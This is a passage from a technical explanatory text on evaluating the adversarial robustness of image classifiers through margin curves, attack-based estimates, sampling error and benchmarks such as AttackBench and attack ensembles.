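The term in brackets is the vulnerable fraction. The invented classifier has an accuracy of 80% and M = 56% at 4/255, so the bound is 80% − 44% = 36%, while its actual robust accuracy is 50%. The 14-point difference comes from inputs that are both mislabelled and close to a boundary, which the bound subtracts twice.

The assumption about labels matters because a classifier can keep the old label for an input whose correct label has changed, and neither curve shows this mistake. If perturbations up to ε can change the correct label of some fraction of the inputs, one has to subtract that fraction as well.

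Tibo and colleagues prove the corresponding result for random noise, which they call trivial but noteworthy. For example, if a classifier is 95% accurate, noise changes its output 2% of the time, and noise changes the correct label 1% of the time, then the classifier's accuracy on noisy inputs is at least 92%.

### A definition without an attack

The area also satisfies Tibo and colleagues' other postulate, that the definition of robustness must not depend on a measuring tool, because the area depends only on the classifier and the data.

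Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, had already shown that without this separation, a measured gain in robustness can disappear under a different attack. Researchers at the time often trained a network on adversarial examples from one algorithm and then tested it with the same algorithm. Bastani and colleagues did this for an MNIST network with an older attack based on L-BFGS, a general optimisation method. The retrained network was more robust than the original when measured with that attack, but not when measured with their own, which searches the region around an input where the network is linear. When they retrained the original network on examples from their own attack, measured robustness improved under both attacks.

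If robustness is defined by margins, the conflicting results for the first retrained network mean that at least one of the attacks gave a misleading estimate, and we can ask which. If it were defined by success rates, the network would be both more robust and no more robust than the original, depending on the attack.

### Average and minimum margin

The minimum margin is the smallest margin in a set of inputs, and it is the radius at which the margin curve first drops below 100%. A basic support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that maximizes the minimum margin on its training data. The average margin can favour a very different boundary. For example, ten points might lie on a line, with one point of class A at 0 and nine points of class B at 2.

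| Boundary at | Accuracy | Smallest margin (mistake = 0) | Average distance | Average (mistake = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| −1 | 90% | 0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Moving the boundary towards the single A point brings it closer to one input and farther from nine others, so the average margin rises. It keeps rising after the boundary has passed the A point and the classifier labels everything B. Giraudon and colleagues drew a similar case with two lines in a plane, where one line had the larger average margin and the other had the larger minimum margin. They considered the second line more robust, and proposed giving less weight to easy inputs. They also objected that the average depends on the choice of test inputs, since it is lower for a sample with many inputs near the boundary. The minimum is even more sensitive to that choice, because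 removing a single input can change it.

Wu and Yu argue that the average margin is the better guide to robustness. They trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell handwritten zeros from ones, a task where a straight boundary can separate the training pictures perfectly. An earlier theorem shows that, on such data, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, gradually approaches the SVM's boundary. The minimum margin rose during training, as the theorem predicts. But the average margin fell sharply in the first few passes through the data and kept falling even after the classifier had stopped making training errors. On the margin curve, training moved the first drop to the right and most of the others to the left.

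Wu and Yu saw the same pattern in neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though they could only approximate the margins there. They note that the two margins need not conflict on a highly symmetric data set.

They then added a term to the training objective that rewards a larger average margin. The term counts only correctly classified inputs and caps each one's margin at a fixed distance, so a few distant inputs cannot dominate the average. These are the results for a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer. For "Lipschitz penalty", they only limited how fast the network's output can change with its input, which their full method also does.

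| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.4 (ℓ2) | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.04% | 9.95% | 0.17 |
| Lipschitz penalty only | 50.09% | 32.62% | 0.45 |
| Full method | 50.36% | 35.67% | 0.54 |

Most of the improvement came with the Lipschitz penalty alone.

Some of Wu and Yu's other figures are also inconsistent with the area identity. For a convolutional MNIST network with standard training, they report a robust accuracy of 87.52% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, and an average margin of 1.01. If 87.52% of the pictures had margins above 2.0, the average would be at least 0.8752 × 2.0 = 1.75. Either their PGD attack missed many adversarial examples, or their approximation of the margins, which rests on a lower bound, was much too low.

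Ding and colleagues' Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training maximizes the average margin more directly. It minimizes an objective that includes the term max(0, d_max − m) for each correctly classified input, where m is the margin and d_max is a chosen limit. This term equals d_max − min(m, d_max), so for a fixed set of correctly classified inputs, minimizing the sum maximizes the area under their margin curve up to d_max. Misclassified inputs contribute an ordinary classification loss instead. In each training step, the algorithm runs PGD to find a direction that leads to an adversarial example, searches along it for the point where the label changes, and adjusts the network to lower the loss at that point. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the nearest such point, with a suitable step size, increases the margin. *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers* (2018) had proposed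 another training term based on the average margin, and suggested a similar limit for distant inputs as future work.

On CIFAR-10, MMA training with d_max = 32/255 gave an area under the measured robust accuracy curve of about 8.9/255, compared with 8.1/255 for adversarial training at 8/255. In the same comparison, Ding and colleagues tested a network trained with TRADES, the method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its area was about 9.3/255, even though TRADES is not designed to increase the average margin.

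## Estimating the curve with adversarial example generators

Exact margins can feasibly be computed only for small neural networks, so researchers estimate the margin curve by attacking a set of test inputs. Tibo and colleagues note that the precision of this estimate depends partly on how effective the adversarial example generator is. It also depends on the number and source of the inputs.

### Minimum-norm attacks

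A minimum-norm attack returns one found distance per input, and the curve follows directly from these distances:

1. Run the attack on each of n test inputs and record the distance of the closest adversarial example it finds.
2. Sort the distances from smallest to largest.
3. Start the curve at 100% at a radius of zero and lower it by 1/n at each found distance.

The area under this step curve is the mean of the distances found, so one can compute it without plotting the curve. To get the robust accuracy curve instead, one records a distance of zero for every input that the classifier mislabels before any perturbation.

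The attack's settings affect the distances. Carlini and Wagner's attack, for example, searches for an image x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(Z_y − max Z_i, 0)

where Z_y is the classifier's score for the correct label and max Z_i is the highest score among the other labels. The first part keeps x′ close to x, and the second part is zero once another label has caught up with the correct one. If c is too small, the image may keep its label. If c is too large, the attack may end at an image that is farther away than necessary. In the appendix to their benchmark, Dong and colleagues report using a binary search to choose c and 100 optimization steps.

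### Fixed-radius attacks

A fixed-radius attack shows only whether it succeeds at one radius, so one has to run it at several. One can search for the smallest successful radius separately for each input. Dong and colleagues did this with BIM, an attack that repeats FGSM in small steps. They ran 20 steps at each radius when the attack could use the network's gradients. If the attack succeeds at 8/255, a binary search tries 4/255 next, and if that fails, 6/255, and so on. The smallest radius that worked is the found distance.

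For FGSM itself, they scanned a series of radii before starting the binary search, because a binary search alone can go wrong. FGSM always moves by the full ε, so it can jump over a region with a different label. For example, it may succeed at a radius of 0.25 and fail at 0.5.

The other way is to use the same grid of radii for every input. An adversarial example within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so a success counts at all larger radii. Suppose an attack breaks 400 of 1,000 inputs at 4/255. At 8/255 it breaks 690, but it misses 15 of the original 400. The correct count at 8/255 is 705. Carrying successes forward prevents the curve from rising, and it saves time because one only has to attack the surviving inputs again.

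The grid leaves the curve's height unknown between two neighbouring radii. Since the curve never rises, however, its height there is at most the value at the left radius and at least the value at the right one. This gives two sums:

left sum = Σ (εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ) · M(εᵢ)

right sum = Σ (εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ) · M(εᵢ₊₁)

The area under the measured curve, up to the last radius, lies between the left and right sums. The same sums can be used for R. For the CIFAR-10 network that Ding and colleagues trained adversarially at 8/255, the published robust accuracies at 0, 4/255, …, 32/255 give a left sum of 9.8/255 and a right sum of 6.4/255. Joining the points with straight lines gives 8.1/255, halfway between the two. With equal spacing, the gap between the sums is the spacing times the total drop of the curve, here 4/255 × 0.849 = 3.4/255. A spacing of 1/255 would reduce the gap to about 0.85/255.

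The straight-line areas for MMA training (8.9/255) and TRADES (9.3/255) also lie between 6.4/255 and 9.8/255, so the sums alone are not enough to determine which of the three networks has the largest area. But a curve measured on thousands of images is usually smooth, so straight lines approximate it well.

The left sum is also an upper bound on the true area for the same inputs, because the true curve cannot be higher than the measured one. The right sum is not a lower bound, because the true area may be smaller than the right sum if the attack missed adversarial examples.

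The two kinds of attack estimate the same curve, so one can check them against each other. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, ran the minimum-norm attack FAB on 10,000 test pictures without limiting the radius. They compared the fraction of correctly labelled pictures for which FAB found a distance above 8/255 with the robust accuracy AutoAttack gives at 8/255. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points across their CIFAR-10 networks and 0.48 points for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

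### Recording a failed search

Sometimes an attack finds no adversarial example for an input. Suppose five inputs have margins 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, so the true average is 0.4. Searching up to a radius of 2, the attack finds the exact margins of the first four inputs but no adversarial example for the last.

| How one records the failure | Estimated area |
|---|---|
| Leave the input out | 0.25 |
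| Distance of 0 | 0.20 |
| Distance of 2, the largest radius searched | 0.60 |

Leaving out an input on which the attack failed makes the classifier seem less robust because the attack was too weak. An attack that succeeded only on the first input, for example, would give an area of 0.1. Recording a zero is worse, because it treats the input as the most vulnerable of all. The input should instead count as surviving at every radius the attack covered. The resulting estimate is too high, but it is a valid upper bound on the area up to the largest of those radii.

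Supplying a starting point often avoids the problem. Some attacks that use only the predicted label, such as the Boundary attack, begin with an image that already has a different label and move it closer to the input. Dong and colleagues began with random pixel values. Once an image with a different label is available, a binary search along the straight line between it and the input always gives a finite found distance, though it may be large.

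### Two attacks on the same inputs

Suppose we run two minimum-norm attacks on the five inputs.

| Input | True margin | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

Each attack alone overestimates the area by more than a quarter, but keeping the smallest distance found for each input gives the exact area. A found distance is never smaller than the margin, so the smaller of two found distances is always at least as accurate. Keeping the smallest amounts to taking the per-input worst case over an ensemble of attacks. Below, "attack frontier" means the curve drawn from these smallest distances. In practice this curve is usually still too high, because for some inputs every attack misses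 the closest adversarial example.

It is important to combine the distances input by input, because the curves show how many inputs each attack broke within a radius, but not which ones. At a radius of 0.2, for example, each attack has broken two inputs, but together they have broken three. Taking the lower of the two curves at each radius would give an area of 0.42. Publishing the distance found for every input, rather than only a curve, therefore lets others improve the estimate later.

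### Attack error

An estimated area can differ from the classifier's true average margin for two reasons, which behave very differently. The first is attack error. Write the found distance for input i as mᵢ + eᵢ, where mᵢ is the margin and eᵢ is the excess, which is never negative. The estimated area is then

mean of (mᵢ + eᵢ) = mean margin + mean excess

The mean excess for attack A is 0.11. Testing a million inputs of the same kind would not reduce it, because each new input has its own excess. Only a better search would, such as one with more steps, more starting points or additional attacks. Attack error always makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

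### Sampling error

Even a perfect attack would leave sampling error, because the test inputs are only a sample from all the inputs the classifier might receive. Another sample could give a higher or a lower curve. At a single radius, the measured height is a simple proportion, so the usual 95% interval applies:

M(ε) ± 1.96 · √( M(ε)(1 − M(ε)) / n )

With n = 1,000 and a height of 50%, this is ±3.1 percentage points. At a height of 10% or 90% it is ±1.9 points.

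An interval of this kind holds for one radius chosen in advance. A statement about the whole curve needs a wider band, since there are many radii at which the sample could be unusual. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band that contains the entire curve with at least 95% probability, whatever its shape:

± √( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) )

For n = 1,000, this is ±4.3 points. If the attack is imperfect, the band covers the curve of found distances that the same attack would give on unlimited inputs. The true margin curve may lie far below that curve, but the band's upper edge is still informative because the true curve is no higher than the curve of found distances.

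The area is an average, so its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the found distances. For Ding and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the published points imply that s is about 6.6/255 if misclassified images count as zero. The table below uses that value.

| Test inputs | Interval at one radius (height 50%) | Band for the whole curve | Standard error of the area |
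|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±13.6 points | 0.66/255 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.3 points | 0.21/255 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±1.4 points | 0.07/255 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.1 point | ±0.14 points | 0.007/255 |

Ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many inputs.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same inputs

Testing both classifiers on the same inputs reduces the sampling error in a comparison. Some pictures are easy for almost every network and others are hard, so a sample with many easy pictures raises both areas. Taking the difference for each input removes much of this shared variation. If dᵢ is the distance found for the first classifier on input i minus the distance found for the second, the standard error of the difference between the areas is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √n.

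Suppose both classifiers have s = 6.6/255 and their found distances have a correlation of 0.8. With 1,000 shared inputs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.13/255. With a separate sample of 1,000 for each classifier, it would be 0.30/255.

Pairing also helps at a single radius. Suppose 500 of 1,000 inputs survive for one classifier and 520 for the other. If we treat the results as separate samples, the difference is 2 ± 4.4 points, which could easily be chance. If we also know that 30 inputs survive only for the first classifier and 50 only for the second, the interval narrows to 2 ± 1.7 points, because the inputs on which the classifiers agree contribute nothing to the difference.

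### A million images

In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether the usual test sets are too small. They used the top five models in RobustBench's ranking for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For the large test set, they selected a million pictures from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned images, removing placeholders for missing images, pictures without content (such as random icons), and statistical outliers.

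The million pictures have no ImageNet labels, so Xie and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. They call the fraction of pictures whose predictions did not change "relative robustness", which is the value of the margin curve M at one radius. Their attack, PMA, is a version of PGD whose loss is the highest probability of any wrong label minus the probability of the correct one.

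Relative robustness was above 59% on the ImageNet test set and below 19% on the million pictures, and the models ranked differently on the two sets. Xie and colleagues describe this as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation.

Their supplementary results suggest another explanation. They also ran the attacks on a random subset of 10,000 of the million pictures, and PMA gave between 16.5% and 18.0% for the five models, so a small test set produced the same low figures. Sampling error could not have hidden a 40-point difference, since it is less than one point for 10,000 images. The difference came from the kind of picture. Many captioned pictures probably show things that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, so the model's prediction may be a near tie that a small change can reverse. Xie and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch between the two collections. The experiment shows that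 a margin curve describes a classifier on one population of inputs, and that testing more inputs from that population reveals little about the curve on another.

The subset also shows the tradeoff between the error from a weaker attack and the error from using fewer pictures. For one of the models, AutoAttack took 22,328 seconds on the subset and PMA took 718. In the time AutoAttack needs for 10,000 pictures, PMA can process about 310,000, which would narrow the 95% interval from about 0.7 points to 0.13. AutoAttack lowered that model's measured height by only 0.1 points, from 16.64% to 16.54%, so the time would have been better spent on more pictures. For the model that Xie and colleagues list as "Mixing", AutoAttack lowered the height by 0.76 points, from 17.40% to 16.64%, so the stronger attack was more useful than extra pictures.

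### Attacking only a subset

Ngnawé and colleagues tried to learn more from a small number of attacks. Their method uses the logit margin, the difference between the classifier's two highest raw scores. If a network gives "cat" a score of 6.0, "dog" 4.5 and every other label a lower score, the logit margin is 1.5. Computing it takes one run of the network and no attack.

They call a classifier margin-consistent if the logit margin puts all inputs in the same order as the true margin. They prove that this holds exactly when, for every radius ε, some threshold λ on the logit margin perfectly separates the inputs with margins up to ε from the rest. To estimate robust accuracy at ε, they proceed as follows:

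1. Choose a small random subset of the test set, for example 500 of 10,000 pictures.
2. Run a minimum-norm attack on the subset to estimate the margins.
3. Choose the λ that best reproduces the subset's robust accuracy at ε.
4. Over the whole test set, count the pictures that the classifier labels correctly and whose logit margin exceeds λ.

Without the requirement of a correct label, the last step estimates M(ε) and needs no labels. Repeating the last two steps for other radii would give a whole curve from the same 500 attacks, although few pictures in the subset would have margins near the ends of the curve.

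Real networks are only approximately margin-consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the agreement between the two orderings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-10, τ was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of the 19 networks, and 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two. Both of those were trained with methods meant to enlarge margins directly, and the one with 0.28 was trained by Ding and colleagues. A threshold set to catch 95% of the vulnerable pictures at 8/255 wrongly flags 13% of the robust pictures for the most consistent CIFAR-10 network and 83% for Ding and colleagues' network. The method is thus least reliable for networks trained to have a large average margin.

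For most networks, the average error in robust accuracy was below 2 points with subsets of 300 or more. This is less impressive than it may seem, because attacking 300 random pictures and reporting the fraction that survived would give an average error of about 2.3 points when robust accuracy is near 50%. The estimates were poor for the two weakly consistent networks.

Ngnawé and colleagues also trained a small additional network to predict margins for these two. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other, but it required attacking 5,000 training images. Errors in the attack also affect all these estimates, because λ depends on the distances the attack finds. If the attack overestimates the margins in the subset, the estimate for the full test set will also be too high.

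### The experiment of Tibo and colleagues

Tibo and colleagues used several generators to compare three ways of training a network. They worked with MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (colour pictures of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey-scale pictures of clothing). For each data set, they trained three networks of the same design:

- a network with ordinary training and no robustness penalty;
- a network with a penalty that Hein and Andriushchenko had proposed in 2017;
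- a network with Tibo and colleagues' own penalty, which involves training a second network alongside the classifier.

The second network, g, turns each picture x into an approximate adversarial example g(x). Its loss has two parts. One is half the squared distance between g(x) and x, and the other is positive as long as the classifier gives g(x) the original label. The classifier meanwhile minimizes its ordinary loss plus

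λ · CE( f(x), f(g(x)) ) / (1 + ‖x − g(x)‖²)

where CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the classifier's outputs for x and g(x) are very different, and λ here sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is largest when g finds a close picture that gets a very different output. Training alternates between the two networks, and this avoids the cost of running a full attack on every picture in every training step.

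A larger λ can make the network more robust but less accurate. Tibo and colleagues therefore tried several values of λ for each penalty and kept the one that gave a test accuracy closest to that of the unpenalized network.

| Data set | Accuracy without a penalty | Points lost with Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty | Points lost with co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.45% | 0.47 | 0.71 |
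| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 1.72 | 2.20 |
| SVHN | 93.30% | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.72% | 0.42 | 0.43 |

They estimated the margins by running FGSM, PGD and BG, an attack by Hein and Andriushchenko, on every picture. They decided that using g would give their own networks an unfair advantage, because a classifier trained against g may resist g better than it resists other attacks.

An adversarial example may lie well beyond the decision boundary, so Tibo and colleagues moved each one back towards the original picture. If x is the original and x′ is the adversarial example, the points on the line between them are x + t(x′ − x), with t between 0 and 1. They used a binary search to look for the smallest t at which the label changes. They then estimated the margin as the distance from the original to the closest of the three resulting points.

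The binary search assumes that the line crosses only one decision boundary. Suppose the label changes at t = 0.2, changes back at 0.4 and changes again at 0.7. The search first checks t = 0.5, where the label is the original one, so it discards everything below 0.5. It then converges to 0.7 and misses the crossing at 0.2. The point it returns is still an adversarial example, so its distance is a valid upper bound, but it is 3.5 times the distance to the first crossing.

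Tibo and colleagues drew a margin curve for each network and compared the areas. They concluded that co-training makes networks more robust and barely changes their accuracy. In an early version of the paper, the area was 1.060 for their Fashion-MNIST network and 0.471 for a network they had trained to be robust to realistic changes instead. Since 1.060 is greater than 1, these areas must be average distances that were not divided by the diameter.

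The test sets contain at least 10,000 pictures each, so sampling error is small. The main uncertainty is whether the three generators came equally close to the true margins of all the networks. Tibo and colleagues reported how often each generator supplied the closest adversarial example. The percentages are for BG, FGSM and PGD, in that order.

| Data set | No penalty | Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty | Co-training with g |
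|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.84 / 0.58 / 1.58 | 71.92 / 0.88 / 27.20 | 13.68 / 0.52 / 85.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.78 / 0.00 / 0.22 | 99.96 / 0.00 / 0.04 | 98.77 / 0.00 / 1.23 |
| SVHN | 93.53 / 6.38 / 0.09 | 92.78 / 7.21 / 0.01 | 92.78 / 7.21 / 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.17 / 6.18 / 0.65 | 92.46 / 7.03 / 0.51 | 82.43 / 6.28 / 11.29 |

BG produced nearly all the closest examples on CIFAR-10 and more than 90% of them on SVHN. On MNIST, the best generator depended on how the network had been trained. PGD produced the closest example in 1.58% of cases for the unpenalized network and in 85.80% for the co-trained one. In the early version of the paper, these figures were 1.15% and 73.14%.

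If Tibo and colleagues had used only BG on MNIST, the measured distance would have been longer for about 2% of the pictures with the unpenalized network and about 86% with their own. Their network's advantage would then have looked larger than it did with all three generators. Using only PGD would have inflated the unpenalized network's distances instead. The percentages do not measure how much the distances would have changed, so the effect on the areas under the curves could be large or small.

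Tibo and colleagues also point out that most of the distances they found come from BG, the attack that Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty is designed to resist. This may have made the networks with that penalty look more robust than they are, in which case co-training's true advantage would be larger than measured.

### Why attack error does not cancel

It is tempting to think that a weak attack is good enough for a comparison, because it overestimates both classifiers. But the difference between two estimated areas is

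true difference + (mean excess for the first classifier − mean excess for the second)

and the bracket is zero only if the attack overestimates both by the same amount. Suppose a second classifier has a true average margin of 0.45 on the five inputs, and attack A happens to find its margins exactly. The attack then gives 0.45 for this classifier and 0.51 for the original one, whose true average is 0.40. The order is wrong, and adding more inputs of the same kind would only make us more confident in it.

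This happens with real models. Xie and colleagues tested leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench at 8/255 with attacks of increasing strength. These are the robust accuracies for five of the models. WRN stands for wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, and RWRN is a variant of it.

| Model | PGD | AutoAttack | 17 attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWRN-70-16 | 73.98% | 71.10% | 71.00% |
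| WRN-70-16 | 73.60% | 70.70% | 70.56% |
| Mixing | 74.96% | 68.06% | 67.07% |
| WRN-28-10, model A | 70.65% | 67.75% | 67.57% |
| WRN-28-10, model B | 70.31% | 67.31% | 67.20% |

The Mixing model ranks first under PGD, third under AutoAttack and fifth under the full set. Between the first and last columns, its score drops 7.9 points, while the others drop about 3 each. Much of that drop comes from PGD's loss function. When Xie and colleagues kept the 100 steps but replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with the difference between the two relevant scores, the Mixing model fell from 74.96% to 69.52%, while RWRN-70-16 fell only from 73.98% to 71.94%.

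Its fall from first place is far too large to be sampling error. But the difference between fourth and fifth place is 0.13 points, or 13 of 10,000 pictures, and could easily reverse on another test set.

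## Measuring how close an attack comes to the smallest perturbation

When two attacks run on the same classifier and inputs, the true average margin is the same for both, so any difference between their areas comes from attack error. The attack with the smaller area is stronger, so researchers can use the area to compare attacks as well as classifiers.

### The frontier and the index

A grade also needs a reference point. Ideally this would be the area under the true curve, but for most neural networks nobody knows it. Cinà and colleagues use the attack frontier instead, drawn from the smallest distance that any attack in their pool found for each input. They compare areas under the robust accuracy curve, so inputs that the classifier mislabels from the start count as having a distance of zero. If R_a is the curve measured with attack a, the area under the robustness evaluation curve (AUREC)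 is

AUREC(a) = ∫₀^ε₀ R_a(ε) dε

The cutoff ε₀ is the smallest radius at which the frontier reaches zero, which is also the largest distance on the frontier. AUREC is the mean of the distances an attack finds, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀.

The score of an attack on one classifier is

index(a) = (R(0)·ε₀ − AUREC(a)) / (R(0)·ε₀ − AUREC(frontier))

R(0) is the clean accuracy, so R(0)·ε₀ is the area that remains if an attack breaks no correctly classified input within the cutoff. Such an attack scores 0, and an attack that matches the frontier on every input scores 1. Cinà and colleagues call this score "local optimality", and its average over several classifiers "global optimality". Scionis and colleagues call it the Attack Optimality Index.

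The five inputs from the previous section have margins of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. Attacks A and B together found every margin exactly, so the frontier has an area of 0.40 and the cutoff is 1.0. The clean accuracy is 1.

| Attack | Full area | Area up to 1.0 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.43 | (1 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.95 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.52 | (1 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.80 |

The full areas are almost equal, but the indices differ widely. Attack A's largest error is on the fifth input, where it found a distance of 1.4 instead of 1.0. This error accounts for 0.08 of its total excess of 0.11, and the cutoff removes it. Attack A would still score 0.95 if it had found a distance of 50 for that input, or no adversarial perturbation. Attack B's errors all lie below the cutoff, so they count in full.

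The cutoff depends on the single most robust input, so that input also affects the scale of the index. Suppose the fifth input had a margin of 5 and attack A found it exactly. The frontier area would be 1.2 and attack A's area 1.23, so the index would be 3.77/3.8, or 0.992. Attack A would make the same errors on the other four inputs as before, but its shortfall would look six times smaller. A difference of half a percentage point between two indices near 100% can therefore matter more than it seems to.

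### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues used the index to rank 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the attacks' inventors. They tested them on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, some with defences and some without. Each attack ran on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 5,000 ImageNet images.

Every attack had a budget of 2,000 queries per picture. A query is one forward pass, which computes the network's output, or one backward pass, which computes a gradient. Most attacks need one of each per step, so the budget allows about 1,000 steps. AttackBench counts the queries with a wrapper around the network. Once an attack has used up its budget, the wrapper returns only correct labels and zero gradients, so the attack can finish without crashing but cannot make further progress. The wrapper also keeps the closest adversarial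 example found so far, since some implementations return the last one even if an earlier one was closer.

Fixed-radius attacks need a search over radii to produce a distance. In ℓ∞, Cinà and colleagues started at 1/255 and doubled the radius after each failure or halved it after each success. Once the attack had succeeded at one radius and failed at another, they switched to binary search. They allowed ten radii, which leaves about 200 queries for each.

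These attacks had the highest average index in each norm:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | targeted APGD, 99.2% |

APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD, and its targeted form aims at several wrong labels in turn. The other three are minimum-norm attacks. APGD's high scores show that a fixed-radius attack with a search over radii can compete with attacks designed to minimize the distance. But APGD can be slow. In ℓ1 on ImageNet, it took about three times as long as PDPGD and scored only 0.7 points more. FGSM, which takes a single step, scored 62.9% in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

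Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its size does not affect the step length. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size.

The averages hide large differences between networks, so the ranking depends strongly on which networks are included. One of the CIFAR-10 networks has a defence that obfuscates gradients, so they give an attack little usable information. FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, scored between 86% and 97% in ℓ2 on the other four networks but 1.2% on this one. It found adversarial examples for nearly all of this network's pictures, but they were so far from the originals that they hardly reduced the area below the cutoff. Averaged over the other four networks, FAB scores 94.0% and the top-ranked DDN 95.3%. With the fifth included, the averages are 75.4% and 92.9%.

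Some published scores for individual networks do not fit the formula. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network in ℓ2, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes. Its success rate of 5.2% is about what the network's initial mistakes alone would produce. Such an attack should score about 0%, but Cinà and colleagues list it at 66.2%. This makes the scores of failed attacks hard to trust, though it does not affect the top of the ranking.

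### Faulty and badly configured code

Two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of starting the attack from five random points at each radius instead of one, which used up the queries before the attack reached small radii. ART's version might do much better with a larger query budget.

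On ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. The two versions use different loss functions by default. Some versions of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack also waste queries because they compute two gradients separately when one backward pass would be enough.

Other problems were programming errors. One attack crashed unless every picture was misclassified after the first step. Another crashed if a label was outside the expected range, and a third failed when it tried to move a picture back into the allowed region. On the AttackBench project page, the developers suggest that incorrect evaluations may have inflated published results, but they do not identify any such result.

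Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, apply these findings to certification. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, and a test with a weak attack could lead someone to certify a system that a better attack easily fools. Cinà and colleagues name three recurring flaws in how researchers evaluate attacks: different target models and metrics, rewritten code that nobody has checked against the original, and unequal computing budgets. They advise practitioners to check an implementation before relying on it. Their evidence comes from the same AttackBench experiments, so the paper adds this recommendation without testing it further.

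### Dividing queries among several attacks

No attack in AttackBench reached 100%, so each one missed some closer adversarial examples that other attacks found. Scionis and colleagues therefore built ensembles of attacks. AttackBench gives every attack the same budget, but an ensemble can give more of its budget to the attacks that contribute most.

The pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, although not all of them work in every norm. One of them, APGD_min, is a new version of APGD that changes its radius as it runs. It estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the gradient, much like the margin formula for a linear classifier, and uses this distance as its first radius. It then shrinks the radius towards the smallest distance found so far after a success, and expands the radius after a failure. This replaces the repeated runs that APGD needs in AttackBench.

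The pool also includes variants of each attack. An attack can aim at each of the nine most likely wrong labels, and most attacks can also start from five random points. With the basic run, that makes up to 15 runs of 1,000 queries each, or 15,000 queries per picture for a single attack.

Scionis and colleagues choose among these runs with a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with no queries for any run.
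2. For every run, consider raising its budget to each higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
3. Divide the resulting gain in the average index by the number of added queries.
4. Make the change with the largest gain per query.
5. Repeat until the total budget is used up or no change helps.

Suppose giving one attack 200 more queries would raise the average index by 0.4 points, while starting another with 100 queries would raise it by 0.3 points. The gains per query are 0.002 and 0.003 points, so the algorithm starts the second attack. It never reverses an earlier choice, so it may miss the best combination. However, trying every combination would take far too long.

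The search takes little computation because one long run records the distances every 10 queries, including those at 100 and 700 queries. Scionis and colleagues still had to run the whole pool on the training networks first, and the ensemble's budget does not include those runs.

The experiments used 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures for each. The algorithm chose its ensembles using 17 of the networks, and the other 13 were held out for testing. It produced ensembles limited to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture. Each larger ensemble extends the one before it, so a user can start with the smallest and continue later. In ℓ∞, the smallest uses 3,200 of its 4,000 queries on APGD_min with two loss functions, and the rest on another minimum-norm attack, FMN. The average index on the 13 held-out networks differed by less than 0.4 points from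 the average on the 17 training networks, so the allocation carried over to networks that were not used to choose it.

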